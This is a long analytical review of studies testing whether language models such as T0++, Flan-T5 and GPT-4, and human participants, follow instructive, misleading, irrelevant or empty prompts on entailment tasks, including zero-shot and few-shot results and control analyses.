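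The same researchers then gave Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, wrong instructions that it had seen in training. For a task about identifying the language of a sentence, for example, the wrong instruction asked which category four words belong to. On average over seven datasets, Flan-T5 did better with these instructions than with correct ones it had not seen, which is the reverse of the ordering assumption. But the comparison changes both the meaning of the instruction and its familiarity, so it shows that familiarity can outweigh meaning, not that meaning has no effect. It also suggests a control that the 2022 experiment lacked, which is to make the instructive and misleading templates equally familiar to the model.

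Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked up to thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of an exact length. In their main analysis of eleven models, answers were the right length 49.5% of the time when the prompt was "Answer using exactly N words", but only 28.9% of the time when it was "Avoid using any number of words other than N", which people would read as the same instruction.

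In a control experiment with nine of the models, Zhan and colleagues kept the request positive and only moved the number to the end of the sentence. Compliance fell from 54.9% to 36.7%, close to the 33.8% for the "avoid" version, which suggests that the negative phrasing did not cause most of the drop. These figures don't carry over to RTE, because counting words while writing is a different sort of task from judging entailment. But they show that a recent model's results can differ by 10 or 20 points between two prompts that ask for the same thing.

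### Edited instructions and tuned vectors

Webson and Pavlick cite two other papers from the same period as reasons to doubt that models need meaningful instructions, but both are weaker evidence than they seem.

Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *GrIPS*, started from instructions written for people and let a program edit them. At each step the program deleted, swapped, paraphrased or restored phrases at random, tried the results on 100 labelled examples, and kept the best version if it beat the current one. Some of the final instructions were incoherent. Accuracy nevertheless rose on average over eight tasks with two possible answers:

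| Model | Original instruction | Edited instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 49.5% | 58.9% |
| InstructGPT babbage | 55.8% | 60.1% |
| InstructGPT curie | 63.7% | 66.1% |

Always giving the most common answer for each task would have scored 59.8%. After the editing, GPT-2 XL, which gained the most, was still below that score, and babbage had only just reached it, so these two models could have gained without getting any better at the task. Curie did better than a constant answer, but it gained the least. The procedure also isn't fully zero-shot, because it uses labelled examples to choose the wording. Prasad and colleagues also found that the search ended with higher accuracy when it began from an instruction for the actual task than when it began from a generic one, so the content of the instruction did affect accuracy.

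The other paper concerns prompts that nobody types. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. In prompt tuning, researchers leave out the words and train a short series of such lists directly, while the model's own weights stay fixed. To interpret a tuned prompt, one can look up the word whose embedding is nearest to each list. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether the words found this way have anything to do with the task. They trained prompts to minimise

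task loss + γ × distance from the embeddings of a chosen text,

where γ sets how closely the prompt must stay to that text. The chosen texts were 32 definitions of other tasks and 30 random sentences. With a version of GPT-2 and five classification datasets, the tuned prompts matched the chosen text almost word for word, and average accuracy fell by 2.3% or less on every dataset, relative to prompts trained without the constraint. On a set of film reviews, for example, it went from 92.4% to 91.9%. A prompt that makes the model classify sentiment can thus read as an instruction to do something else.

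That result is a reason not to read tuned prompts as if they were sentences. It provides little evidence about how a model responds to a typed sentence, because training stored its information about the task in the small differences between the trained numbers and the real embeddings. Khashabi and colleagues also trained on labelled data for 2,000 steps, so their results are not zero-shot.

One of their results bears on the ordering assumption. On all five datasets, accuracy fell more when prompts were paired with the definition of another task (2.2% on average) than when they were paired with a random sentence (0.6%). The misleading instruction seems to have influenced the model slightly.

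### Why failing prompts don't refute the argument

In other results, wording makes a large difference. In the best-known example, recounted in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025), Kojima and colleagues (2022) found that adding "Let's think step by step." to a question can significantly raise scores on benchmarks for various tasks. The sentence contains no worked examples and no hint about the problem, but it does describe a sensible way to work. It would be surprising for it to help so much if added text helped only by making the input look familiar. In T0++ itself, the templates about French and sports news failed about as badly as misleading prompts should.

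Webson and Pavlick answer this kind of evidence by saying that they compare averages to be fair to the models, but that for their question "existence proofs alone are still alarming". A person who understood the grammar question would not score 78% on entailment with it, no matter how sensibly they handled the question about French. One such result is enough to show that the model is not reading that prompt as a person would.

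The reply is right about the grammar template, where T0++ scored far from what it would have scored by following the instruction. But anyone who writes ten misleading prompts and reports the best will find one that does well, especially when scores vary by nine points among prompts that mean the same thing. A single such result shows that T0++ sometimes failed to do what it was asked, and it may sometimes have succeeded on the templates about French and sports news. These results don't show how the model treats instructions in general.

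### Removing the instruction altogether

The null templates of 2022 gave too little data to show what happens without an instruction. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* has much more data, but on multiple-choice questions rather than entailment. Its instruction was to pick the correct option and respond with only that option's label, which was a letter, numeral or Roman numeral. Removing the instruction changed average accuracy across 17 models as follows.

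| Option labels | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | −5.7 points | −2.9 points |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.9 points | −2.6 points |
| I, II, III, IV | −10.8 points | −8.5 points |

All these losses are statistically significant except the one for letters on MMLU. Results for individual models vary widely around the averages. With letters on MMLU, one 32-billion-parameter model lost 36 points, while one 1.5-billion-parameter model gained almost 15.

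The scoring accepted only the bare label, so a model that wrote out the correct answer in words got no mark. Such errors were common even with the instruction in place, so the losses aren't evidence that the models didn't know the task. One small model, Phi-3, scored 64.4% on MMLU with numerals and 0.03% with letters, a drop that missing subject knowledge can't explain. When the experimenters blanked out the options and left only the labels, random guessing among the four labels would have scored 25%. The models averaged 23.3% with numerals but 13.9% with letters and 13.0% with Roman numerals.

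Numerals therefore give the fairest estimate of the instruction's effect, because the models could at least produce them reliably. With numerals, the instruction added about two points. Most of these models could apparently infer the task from the question and its options, which made A3, the prediction that instructive prompts beat null ones, unlikely to hold.

### Irrelevant prompts and current models

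There seems to be no published rerun of the full 2022 set of templates on models from 2025 or 2026, though one would be easy to miss. The closest recent experiment uses irrelevant prompts but no misleading ones. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts that are unrelated to a task but produce high scores on it. They had a language model write 24 candidates about style, ritual or persona, and filtered out any that used the task's vocabulary, such as "equation" or "calculate" for mathematics. They scored the rest on labelled questions, had the model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the best prompt on a separate set of questions.

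Averaged over seven benchmarks, the winning prompts scored within about a point of the best standard method on three models of 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-27B, they scored 73.2%, compared with 68.0% for a method that optimises genuine task instructions. On one benchmark of hard science questions, near-gibberish prompts did about as well with this model as readable prose (55.2% and 54.4%).

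Those numbers challenge the ordering assumption less than they seem to, because every prompt in the search, however strange, had to correctly instruct the model to answer the user's question directly. The question then specified the task, so a person told to speak like a lighthouse keeper and answer the question would also answer it.

On a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% with the standard methods and 92% with the unrelated prompt. The comparison doesn't include an empty prompt, so either the unrelated text helped or the standard prompts could have lowered the scores. A model trained to work through such problems may do best without instructions on how to solve them.

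When Batorski and colleagues used the prompt their search had found for medical questions on the arithmetic problems, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo's score fell from 89.7% to 14.2%. As with the remarks about zoning and inflections in 2022, two prompts that are equally irrelevant to a human reader had very different effects on the model.

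## How people answer when the instruction is misleading

Webson and Pavlick compared their models with an imagined person, not with real people. In 2023, Webson and colleagues gave the prompts to several hundred participants and the same items to four models.

### The experiment

The researchers collected 597 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants earned 50 cents plus 10 cents for each correct answer. Nobody told them what would count as correct, only that each page would have a short paragraph containing a yes-or-no question.

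Each participant answered one test item, a pair of texts inside a prompt, and then four control items. They received no feedback on any of their answers. Someone who sees many test items might work out which task is being scored, so giving each person only one is about as close as people can come to a zero-shot test.

The 22 prompts produced 194 items. Each of the five instructive, five irrelevant and two null prompts came with 12 pairs from RTE and MNLI, another entailment dataset. Each of the ten misleading prompts came with five pairs, which the researchers picked by hand so that the named task and entailment always had opposite answers (a label agreement of 0). They also reworded the prompts to make clear which text a question was about.

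One misleading item begins by saying that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female a doe, as with deer. The prompt asks whether there are lots of similar words between that passage and the next sentence, "A Female rabbit is called a buck?" Every word of the sentence appears in the passage, so the answer to the prompt is "yes", but the passage contradicts the sentence, so the entailment answer is "no". Responses are scored against the entailment answer, so a participant who compares the words as asked scores 0, while one who judges whether the statement is true scores 1. Judging the statement is tempting because the item ends with a false statement and a question mark.

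The answer that followed the instruction was usually the same for all five pairs of a prompt. It was "yes" for the questions about shared words, grammar and starting with "the", and "no" for those about paraphrase, same meaning, summary and sports news. The effect of a habit of always giving the same answer therefore largely cancels out over the whole set.

### People followed the misleading instructions

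Webson and colleagues calculated accuracy on entailment for each prompt and reported the median for each kind of prompt. The figures for people exclude 93 participants who finished all five questions in less than about 33 seconds.

| Kind of prompt | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 78.1% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Misleading | 26.8% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% |
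| Irrelevant | 75.9% | 70.8% | 54.2% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Null | 73.0% | 79.2% | 50.0% | 70.8% | 66.7% |

People scored 51 points lower with misleading prompts than with instructive ones, as the ordering assumption (A1) predicts. Their score with misleading prompts was 27%, which means that most people were answering a different question. The misleading items used different pairs of texts, which might have been harder to judge, but harder pairs could only push a score down towards 50%, the score expected from guessing.

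The score is still well above the 0 that perfect obedience would give. If people made no mistakes on the named tasks and were 78% accurate when they judged entailment instead, the expected-score formula gives a compliance of about 66%. That may be too low, because some participants were probably guessing. Suppose some guessed and the rest never made a mistake. To bring the instructive score down to 78%, about 44% of participants would have to be guessers, who would contribute 22 points under every kind of prompt. Only five of the 27 points would then come from attentive people judging entailment, which means about one attentive person in eleven did so. True compliance is probably between these two estimates.

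Answers also varied a good deal between misleading prompts. Nobody gave the entailment answer to "Does the above have the same meaning as ...?", while 77% of people did for another misleading prompt. These individual figures are rough, because spreading 504 people evenly over the items would put only about 13 on each misleading prompt. With 13 people, an observed 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. The overall result is much firmer because about 130 people received a misleading item.

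### Entailment as the default task

People scored 76% with irrelevant prompts, almost as high as with instructive ones. This contradicts A2, the prediction that instructive prompts lead to higher scores than irrelevant ones. People scored 79% with the remark about inflections, a prompt with which Webson and Pavlick had doubted that a person could match T0++'s 72%.

Webson and colleagues suggest that people treat entailment as a kind of default task when they have no useful instruction. The earlier formula for irrelevant prompts, in which a reader either falls back on entailment or guesses, gives an estimate of how often they do this. With an accuracy of 78.1% on entailment and a score of 75.9%, people would have fallen back on entailment about 92% of the time.

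The difference between the instructive and irrelevant scores is about two points, with a standard error of around five. The experiment therefore can't rule out a real gap of perhaps ten points, but it does rule out the 28-point gap that would appear if people were just guessing.

Participants had some help finding the default task. A question mark followed the quoted statement, and the researchers had told them to expect a yes-or-no question on every page. Two of the five irrelevant prompts also contain questions, one about piety and one about boiling bonito flakes, but neither is related to the passage.

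The support for A3, that instructive prompts beat null ones, is weaker than the paper suggests. Webson and colleagues call A3 consistent with how people behaved, but the medians differ by only five points and the study used just two null prompts. People scored 62% with one and 84% with the other, and the 84% is higher than the median for instructive prompts. The order of the two texts may explain the gap between the null prompts, since one of them puts the hypothesis before the premise.

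The researchers therefore withdrew their earlier claim, based on the 2022 results, that high scores with irrelevant prompts count against a model's understanding of instructions. They kept the claim that a model's failure to follow misleading prompts is a cause for concern.

### Four models on the same items

The four models were T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Unlike T0++, Flan-T5 had entailment data in its training. OpenAI had published little about how it trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers used rank classification for T0++ and Flan-T5. This method requires probabilities that OpenAI no longer made available, so the researchers used the first word of each reply from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also told these two models to expect a short paragraph with a yes-or-no question, much as they had told the human participants.

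Like people, all four models scored higher with instructive prompts than with misleading ones. Scores on the misleading prompts distinguish the models from people better, because a reader who mostly follows the misleading instruction must score below 50%, and GPT-4 was the only model that did.

Summed across the individual prompts, Flan-T5 gave the entailment answer on 38 of the 50 misleading items, T0++ on 29, GPT-3.5 on 26 and GPT-4 on 19. People gave it about 32% of the time, which would be 16 of 50.

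Webson and colleagues conclude that T0++, Flan-T5 and, to a lesser extent, GPT-3.5 tend to judge entailment whatever the prompt asks. This fits Flan-T5, which was trained on entailment and gave the entailment answer on three quarters of the items. It fits T0++ and GPT-3.5 less well. Their scores of 26 and 29 out of 50 are about what random guessing would produce, but a model would also get them by following the instruction on about a third of the items and judging entailment on the rest. Both models scored 83% with instructive prompts, so they weren't guessing there, but the misleading prompts could have confused them without making them switch to judging entailment. Both still followed misleading instructions less often than people did.

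The paper's main example is the same-meaning prompt, which asks whether a passage and a hypothesis mean the same thing. For this prompt, the researchers chose hypotheses that followed from the passage but were tangential to its main point. T0++ and GPT-4 scored 100%, answering all five times that the two meant the same thing. Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 60%, and people scored 0.

This was the only misleading prompt with which people scored 0 and the only one with which T0++ scored 100%. Each prompt had only five pairs, so a single different answer would change a score by 20 points.

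GPT-4 came closest to people overall, but its scores varied far more between prompts than theirs did. It scored 0% with four of the ten misleading prompts and 100% with two. A model that ignored its instructions at random would seldom produce so many extreme scores. It seems more likely that GPT-4 settled on one interpretation of each prompt, obeying some completely and consistently reading "same meaning" as something looser in others. But a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to a particular wording would produce the same scores, because the five pairs for a prompt nearly always shared one answer.

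The models resembled people more closely with irrelevant prompts, though not as closely as the paper implies. Its example is the remark about inflections, where people scored 79%, T0++ and Flan-T5 83%, GPT-4 75% and GPT-3.5 67%. This was unusually high for Flan-T5, whose other reported scores with irrelevant prompts were 42%, 50% and 58%, and whose median of 54% is close to guessing. Flan-T5 therefore gave more entailment answers with misleading prompts than with irrelevant ones, the opposite of what people did. The models' medians also seem to rest on four irrelevant prompts each, not five. The median of five scores on 12 items would be a whole number of twelfths, and 54.2% and 70.8% are not.

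People's scores with irrelevant prompts ranged only from 72% to 83%, compared with 50% to 83% for T0++. People's scores may have varied less because they assumed a default task, which would let them ignore the irrelevant sentence and answer the same question each time.

### The control items

Participants could have scored low with misleading prompts simply because they couldn't judge entailment. Careful and careless readers could also have scored very differently, which the low scores alone wouldn't show. The four control items address both possibilities. Two used a misleading prompt and tested whether participants could do the task it named. The other two used an instructive prompt and tested entailment.

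Participants whose test item had a misleading prompt saw the same prompt again on the named-task controls. The new pairs had the opposite correct answer, so someone who said "yes" to everything could not follow the prompt both times.

Webson and colleagues repeated the analysis for several groups of participants:

| Participants included | Number | Instructive | Misleading | Irrelevant | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
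| Everyone, including the fastest | 597 | 71.8% | 36.6% | 72.7% | 68.1% |
| Main analysis | 504 | 78.1% | 26.8% | 75.9% | 73.0% |
| Both entailment controls right | 384 | 79.2% | 28.6% | 79.2% | 74.3% |
| Both named-task controls right | 238 | 85.7% | 0% | 83.3% | 66.3% |
| All four controls right | 186 | 90.9% | 0% | 88.9% | 63.3% |

Participants who got both entailment controls right scored about the same with misleading prompts as the full group, so poor entailment judgement doesn't explain the low scores. These people could judge entailment but usually did the task the prompt named instead.

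Among the 238 people who got both named-task controls right, the median with misleading prompts fell to 0. Selecting people this way nearly guarantees that result, because anyone who obeyed a misleading prompt on both controls had probably obeyed it on the test item a minute earlier. The result still shows that many people obeyed consistently.

The same group's scores with irrelevant prompts are more informative. These participants followed misleading instructions on both controls, so they were clearly reading the prompts. Yet with an irrelevant prompt they scored 83% on entailment, and those who got all four controls right scored 89%. Inattention therefore can't explain the failure of A2, since even careful readers default to entailment when the prompt contains no instruction to follow.

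The null scores move in the opposite direction. Instructive prompts beat null ones by 28 points among the participants who got everything right, compared with five points in the main analysis. A3 may hold for careful readers, but only about 20 of these 186 people would have seen a null prompt.

The control results also count against part of the researchers' case. The researchers consider them convincing evidence that participants were competent at the tasks, which is reasonable for entailment, where 76% got both items right. On the named tasks only 47% did, and random guessing would give 25%. That share varied from 12% to 67% between prompts, and for three of the ten prompts more people got both items wrong than got both right. The named task and entailment had opposite answers on these items too, so every wrong answer was also the entailment answer. This means that for a few of the prompts,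 people leaned towards entailment much as the models did. They may have found the wording unclear or skipped it.

Experience with similar studies might produce such a leaning, because regular Mechanical Turk workers may have answered many entailment questions for pay. Webson and colleagues tested this in a pilot with 29 people who said they had never done tasks for language research. Compared with 67 people from an unfiltered pilot, these newcomers scored higher with instructive prompts and much lower with misleading ones. Newcomers may therefore follow instructions more strictly, but the 29 people were spread across about 20 prompts, so many of the individual scores depend on one or two answers. The researchers call the pilot inconclusive.

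If the difference is real, it doesn't seem to be because newcomers are more careful in general. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, a study of Mechanical Turk samples, 78.6% of inexperienced workers passed all four attention checks, compared with 81.2% of a standard sample. Instead, workers who have done many entailment tasks may have learned to expect another one.

### How often people skip instructions

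Some of the entailment answers under misleading prompts may come from people who never read the instruction. To measure how common this is, Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, gave participants a survey question that looked like the others, but its text told them to ignore the answer options and do something else to show they had read it. Between 14% and 46% of people failed, depending on the sample. The lowest rate came from students with a supervisor in the room.

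People who failed the check also failed to respond to wording elsewhere. In one task, participants imagined being on a hot beach and named the most they would pay for a can of soda. Half read that it came from a fancy resort, the other half that it came from a run-down grocery store. In the sample of 213 where 46% had failed the check, this detail had no significant effect overall. The results were quite different for the people who passed:

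| Participants | Resort | Grocery store |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | $3.04 | $2.05 |
| Failed the check | $2.43 | $3.05 |
| Failed at first, then had to reread until they passed | $3.23 | $2.13 |

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which participants could not go on until they passed. Those who had failed at first responded to the wording like everyone else once they had read the instructions properly. They had been indifferent to the wording earlier because they hadn't read it, so that indifference can't show whether they could understand it.

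Oppenheimer and colleagues also anticipate the idea of a default task. They note that people can often fill in a survey correctly without reading the instructions, as long as their default interpretation matches what the researcher wants. For example, a person who skips the instructions when asked for demographic details will give their own, which is a mistake only if the researcher wanted details about the person's best friend. Similarly, someone who skips the prompt in an entailment task may still judge entailment and be marked correct, whether the prompt was instructive or misleading.

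Later studies find similar rates. In *Shifting students toward testing*, the instructions for a memory task included one of the answers, the word "bronco". Only 40 of 56 participants used it, so the researchers infer that nearly 30% had not read the instructions. *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024) gave people and a language model the same writing instructions, and 91 of 451 people could not correctly recall theirs afterwards.

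Long instructions at the start of a study are easier to miss than one line in the middle of a short item. Only about 7% of students failed a short check by Oppenheimer and colleagues that told them to click on a blue dot instead of a scale. In *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, at least 95% of each Mechanical Turk sample followed a one-line request to select "Satisfied". The misleading prompts of 2023 are closer to these short checks than to long instructions.

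Skipping the misleading instruction could explain a good part of the 27% that people scored, but probably not all of it. Someone who skips the sentence between the two texts is in much the same position as a participant with a null prompt, and would score about 73%. If 7% of people skipped the instruction and everyone else obeyed it perfectly, and so scored 0%, the overall score would be about 5%. If 20% skipped it, the overall score would be about 15%.

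Some people who fail an attention check apparently understand the request and decline to follow it. In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, Silber reports that 61% of the people who failed a check seemed to have done so deliberately, and that more people passed when they were given a comprehensible reason for it. In the 2023 experiment, someone who deliberately ignored the prompt would be hard to distinguish from someone who had misunderstood it.

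### How far the result extends

The researchers had to hand-pick pairs to get a label agreement of 0, but this may have made the instructions easier to follow, because they looked for pairs that were as easy and unambiguous as possible. With an ordinary RTE pair, someone trying to follow the summary prompt could be unsure whether a detail belongs in a summary. The experiment shows that people usually follow a misleading instruction when the task it names is easy, but it is less informative about harder cases.

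The workers were all in the United States and had approval rates above 98% on Mechanical Turk, so they had a record of giving requesters what they asked for. Being paid for each correct answer gave them another reason to do the task as stated, or to guess what the researchers wanted. People without these incentives might comply less.

Entailment was the only scored task, and Webson and colleagues acknowledge that people may default to it more naturally than to tasks such as judging sentiment. They argue that this strengthens the result for misleading prompts, because people had to resist a strong tendency to judge entailment to follow the instructions. That is a fair argument for A1.

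The choice of task, however, weakens the evidence against A2. People scored well with irrelevant prompts because the task they did by default was also the scored one. If the researchers had marked the same answers for grammar, people who ignored the remark about zoning and judged whether the statement was true would have scored about as well as guessers, and A2 would have looked correct. The experiment therefore refutes A2 for entailment, but the prediction could still hold for tasks that nobody would do unprompted.

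The models in the comparison date from 2023 or earlier. Later tests such as *Inverse IFEval* and *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* give newer models instructions that conflict with a familiar task, but no later study seems to have given the same misleading instructions to both people and current models.

The nearest recent comparison concerns misleading hints. PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* describes a game in which players chose between baskets. When the researchers highlighted information about poor choices, people used it 57% of the time, and most of the models did so 83% to 100% of the time. Here it was the models that went along with the misleading text. Unlike an instruction, though, a hint leaves the player's goal unchanged, so ignoring a bad one helps the player. Someone who ignores "Is the above text French?" has not answered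 the question.

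## Few-shot results and the effect of labelled examples

The ordering assumption is weaker in few-shot tests than in zero-shot tests because the labelled examples show which task is being scored, whatever the prompt asks. A reader who understands a misleading instruction therefore has a reason to ignore it.

Webson and Pavlick allowed for this by comparing how fast models learn. Models should do better with instructive templates than with misleading ones when they have few examples, and the gap should close as the number of examples grows.

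### Scores after 16 or 32 examples

The table gives the median accuracy on RTE for each kind of template. The four smaller models had 32 examples and the four larger ones had 16, the only number Webson and Pavlick tried with the larger models. GPT-3 had its examples in the prompt, while the other models trained on theirs.

| Model (examples) | Instructive | Moderate | Extreme | Irrelevant | Null |
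|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (32) | 70.2% | 65.2% | 70.8% | 72.9% | 63.2% |
| T5 770M (32) | 60.5% | 58.8% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 57.2% |
| T5 3B (32) | 62.3% | 60.1% | 61.9% | 63.4% | 59.4% |
| T0 3B (32) | 75.5% | 74.9% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-3 (16) | 65.3% | 65.0% | 61.7% | 61.0% | Below 50% |
| T5 11B (16) | 66.8% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 64.3% | 55.6% |
| T0 11B (16) | 79.4% | 79.4% | 74.0% | 79.1% | 69.9% |
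| T0++ (16) | 83.2% | 81.6% | 80.5% | 82.7% | 75.1% |

Most of the gaps between instructive and misleading templates are small. The largest is about seven points, for T5 11B.

ALBERT's results across all example counts come closest to the predicted pattern. Its gap between instructive and moderately misleading templates was 1.8 points at four examples and 1.1 at eight. It rose to 6.1 at 16 and 5.1 at 32, then fell to 2.4 at 64 and 0.9 at 128. With four examples, ALBERT scored only 58% even with instructive templates, so a misleading one couldn't lower the score much. By 128 examples, the labels had made the instruction unnecessary. In between, misleading wording more than cancelled the benefit of doubling the number of examples. ALBERT scored lower with moderately misleading templates after 32 examples (65.2%) than with instructive ones after 16 (67.0%).

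Extremely misleading templates did not hurt ALBERT's performance at 32 examples, although a model that followed them would do badly. ALBERT is also small and has no instruction tuning, so it would be rash to conclude that it was reading the instructions. T5 3B also did better with the extremely misleading templates than with the moderately misleading ones, whereas the T0 models did worse. T0 3B's gap for extremely misleading templates shrank from 4.7 points at four examples to 2.2 at 128, while its gap for moderately misleading ones never exceeded about a point.

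Results are less consistent on Adversarial NLI, a harder dataset with three possible answers. T0 3B's gap for extremely misleading templates peaked at 3.3 points after 128 examples and had almost vanished by 1,024. ALBERT's gap stayed between two and three points for most of the range, with no clear trend.

### What 16 examples changed

Comparing the two largest T0 models with and without examples is more informative than the few-shot scores alone. These are mean accuracies for each kind of template.

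| Kind | T0 11B, no examples | T0 11B, 16 examples | T0++, no examples | T0++, 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 75.7% | 79.6% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| Misleading, moderate | 71.0% | 78.6% | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Misleading, extreme | 61.4% | 73.4% | 63.5% | 80.3% |
| Irrelevant | 63.1% | 79.4% | 57.7% | 82.1% |

Adding 16 labelled examples raised T0++'s score by less than a point with instructive templates and by 17 points with extremely misleading ones, shrinking the gap between the two from 19 points to three. The small gain with instructive templates means T0++ learned almost nothing about judging entailment from the examples. They seem to have helped mainly by showing it which task to do.

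A reader who understood the misleading instructions and then noticed that the labels contradicted them would improve in the same way. Webson and Pavlick nevertheless count T0++'s few-shot scores, though not its zero-shot scores, as evidence against understanding. The few-shot scores don't support that conclusion, because after 16 examples a reader who understood the instructions and one who ignored them would both do well.

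The few-shot results don't show that T0++ understood the instructions either. Irrelevant templates gained the most, 24 points, even though they contain no instruction for the model to abandon. Perhaps unusual text disrupts the model and a little training corrects this.

### The significance tests

For each model, Webson and Pavlick used the same two tests as in the zero-shot comparison to check whether instructive templates scored higher than each of the other kinds. These are their few-shot results.

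| Model | Instructive beats moderate | Instructive beats extreme | Instructive beats irrelevant | Instructive beats null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| T5 770M | No | No | No | No |
| T5 3B | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| T0 3B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| T5 11B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| T0 11B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| T0++ | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-3 | No | No | No | Yes |

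According to the paper's text, every model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one kind of misleading template, but the table shows that this isn't true of T5 770M or GPT-3. Neither exception means much. T5 770M was still near 60% after 32 examples, so misleading templates could not lower its accuracy by much. GPT-3 had only one run per template, because repeated runs were expensive and OpenAI capped monthly use, so there are only ten instructive scores to compare with five of each misleading kind.

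A difference marked "no" in the table can also be as large as one marked "yes". T0++'s mean score was 2.8 points lower with moderately misleading templates than with instructive ones, and 2.9 points lower with extremely misleading ones. Only the 2.8-point difference was significant, because scores varied more with the extremely misleading templates.

No model did significantly better with instructive than with irrelevant templates. In 2022 this looked like the strongest evidence that models don't understand instructions, but it became much weaker evidence once people were found to ignore irrelevant sentences too.

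Punctuation also explains part of the models' success with irrelevant templates. When Webson and Pavlick removed the quotation marks and question mark from these templates, the scores of ALBERT and T0 3B dropped substantially. Removing them from the instructive templates made no significant difference to these two models. With null templates, ALBERT also learned poorly when the hypothesis simply came before the premise, but it learned as fast as with instructive templates when the punctuation that Schick and Schütze used was added. The marks may have helped the models identify the hypothesis as the statement in question, as they would help a person. T5 3B doesn't fit this explanation, since its scores with irrelevant templates were the same with or without the punctuation.

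### Scoring the best checkpoint

The models that trained on their examples went through them 30 times, or 20 times for the 11-billion-parameter models. Webson and Pavlick saved versions of each model during training, called checkpoints, and kept the one with the highest accuracy on the development pairs. They reported accuracy on those same pairs, so every few-shot score except GPT-3's is the highest that any of the model's checkpoints reached.

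Taking the best score across checkpoints raises results by chance alone. If a model guessed randomly on the development pairs in thirty independent rounds, its best score would average about 56%. The real effect must be smaller because successive checkpoints resemble one another, but it could account for much of T5 770M's gain over chance with four examples, when its median scores were between 53% and 56%.

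Selecting the best checkpoint could also narrow the gaps between templates. Suppose a model needs two passes through the examples to learn entailment with an instructive template and 15 with a misleading one. Its best checkpoints might score the same, even though the instruction made it learn much faster. Accuracy may also fluctuate more during training with a misleading template, in which case picking the best checkpoint would raise that template's score more.

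It is hard to tell how much this matters. Most models reached their highest accuracy very early in training, which suggests that long delays under misleading templates were uncommon. T5 11B also kept a gap of seven points despite the checkpoint selection. Choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of pairs would have removed the doubt about chance. Reporting accuracy after each pass would have shown learning speed in the ordinary sense, as well as the number of examples needed.

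### Changing the target words

Webson and Pavlick also kept the template fixed and changed the words that stood for the answers. Besides "yes" and "no", they used similar pairs such as "true" and "false", arbitrary pairs such as "cat" and "dog", and reversed pairs in which "no" stood for entailment. The labelled examples used the same answer words as the test, so a model could still score well by learning from them what each word meant.

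Changing the label words mattered far more than changing the template. With ALBERT's best instructive template, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy after 32 examples by 22.2 points. With arbitrary words, models often failed to reach 60% even after 64 examples. Models also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree" than with "yes" and "no", although these should be easy substitutes, and needed 256 examples to close the gap. Adding a hint such as "True or false?" to the template often made things worse.

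In the most striking comparison, T0 3B learned substantially faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph starts with "the", with "yes" and "no" as answers, than from one that asked whether the hypothesis is true, with "cat" and "dog" as answers. People should find the "cat" and "dog" version easier. Its question is already about entailment, so they would need only one or two examples to work out which animal means "yes". With the other version, they would have to discover that the task is entailment and not the question in the template. Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues (2017) in which adults learned an arbitrary link between quantities and shapes without verbal instructions, and reached 60% accuracy in 18 trials.

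The result shows that a model's few-shot score can depend more on its existing associations with particular words than on the template's instructions. Given a passage and a statement to judge, T0 3B probably favours "yes" when the statement follows from the passage and "no" when it doesn't. It has no such preference for "cat" and "dog", so training has to create one. That would also explain why a misleading template did so little harm with "yes" and "no", because the model would only have to keep answering as it already did.

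### People who receive feedback

Webson and colleagues ran a small pilot to see how people respond to misleading instructions once they learn the correct answers. Each undergraduate answered 32 items under a single instruction. Some learned after each item whether their answer matched the entailment key, and others received no feedback. They earned $15 plus 25 cents for each correct answer. Only eight students received feedback, so each of the five instructions was tested with feedback on just one or two people.

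The student with the instructive prompt answered all 32 items correctly. Those with the irrelevant prompt did almost as well, with or without feedback.

With the paraphrase prompt, feedback changed which task students did. Students without feedback judged paraphrase, as the prompt asked, and scored much lower on entailment. One student with feedback began by checking whether the second text captured the main details of the first, then found that "comprehensiveness is not a factor" and checked instead whether the second text was correct given the passage. This student had worked out how entailment differs from paraphrase, although the prompt never mentioned entailment.

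The grammar prompt was harder to recover from. One student who received feedback never settled on a single rule, but mixed gut feeling, grammar and factual accuracy, and ended with a much lower score. Another eventually worked out the task and suggested that the real question was "Is this statement true based on the context given in the paragraph".

Two students who were given the grammar prompt without feedback also drifted towards judging whether the statement was accurate. Nearly every sentence looked grammatical to them, so the literal answer was almost always "yes", and they began to doubt that the researchers wanted them to judge grammar. People can therefore pick up clues about the scored task from a series of items, even without labels.

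The pilot is far too small to measure how fast people learn, but it shows that some people who read an instruction carefully will replace it when the answers contradict it. Whether people who do this still understand the instruction is a separate question.

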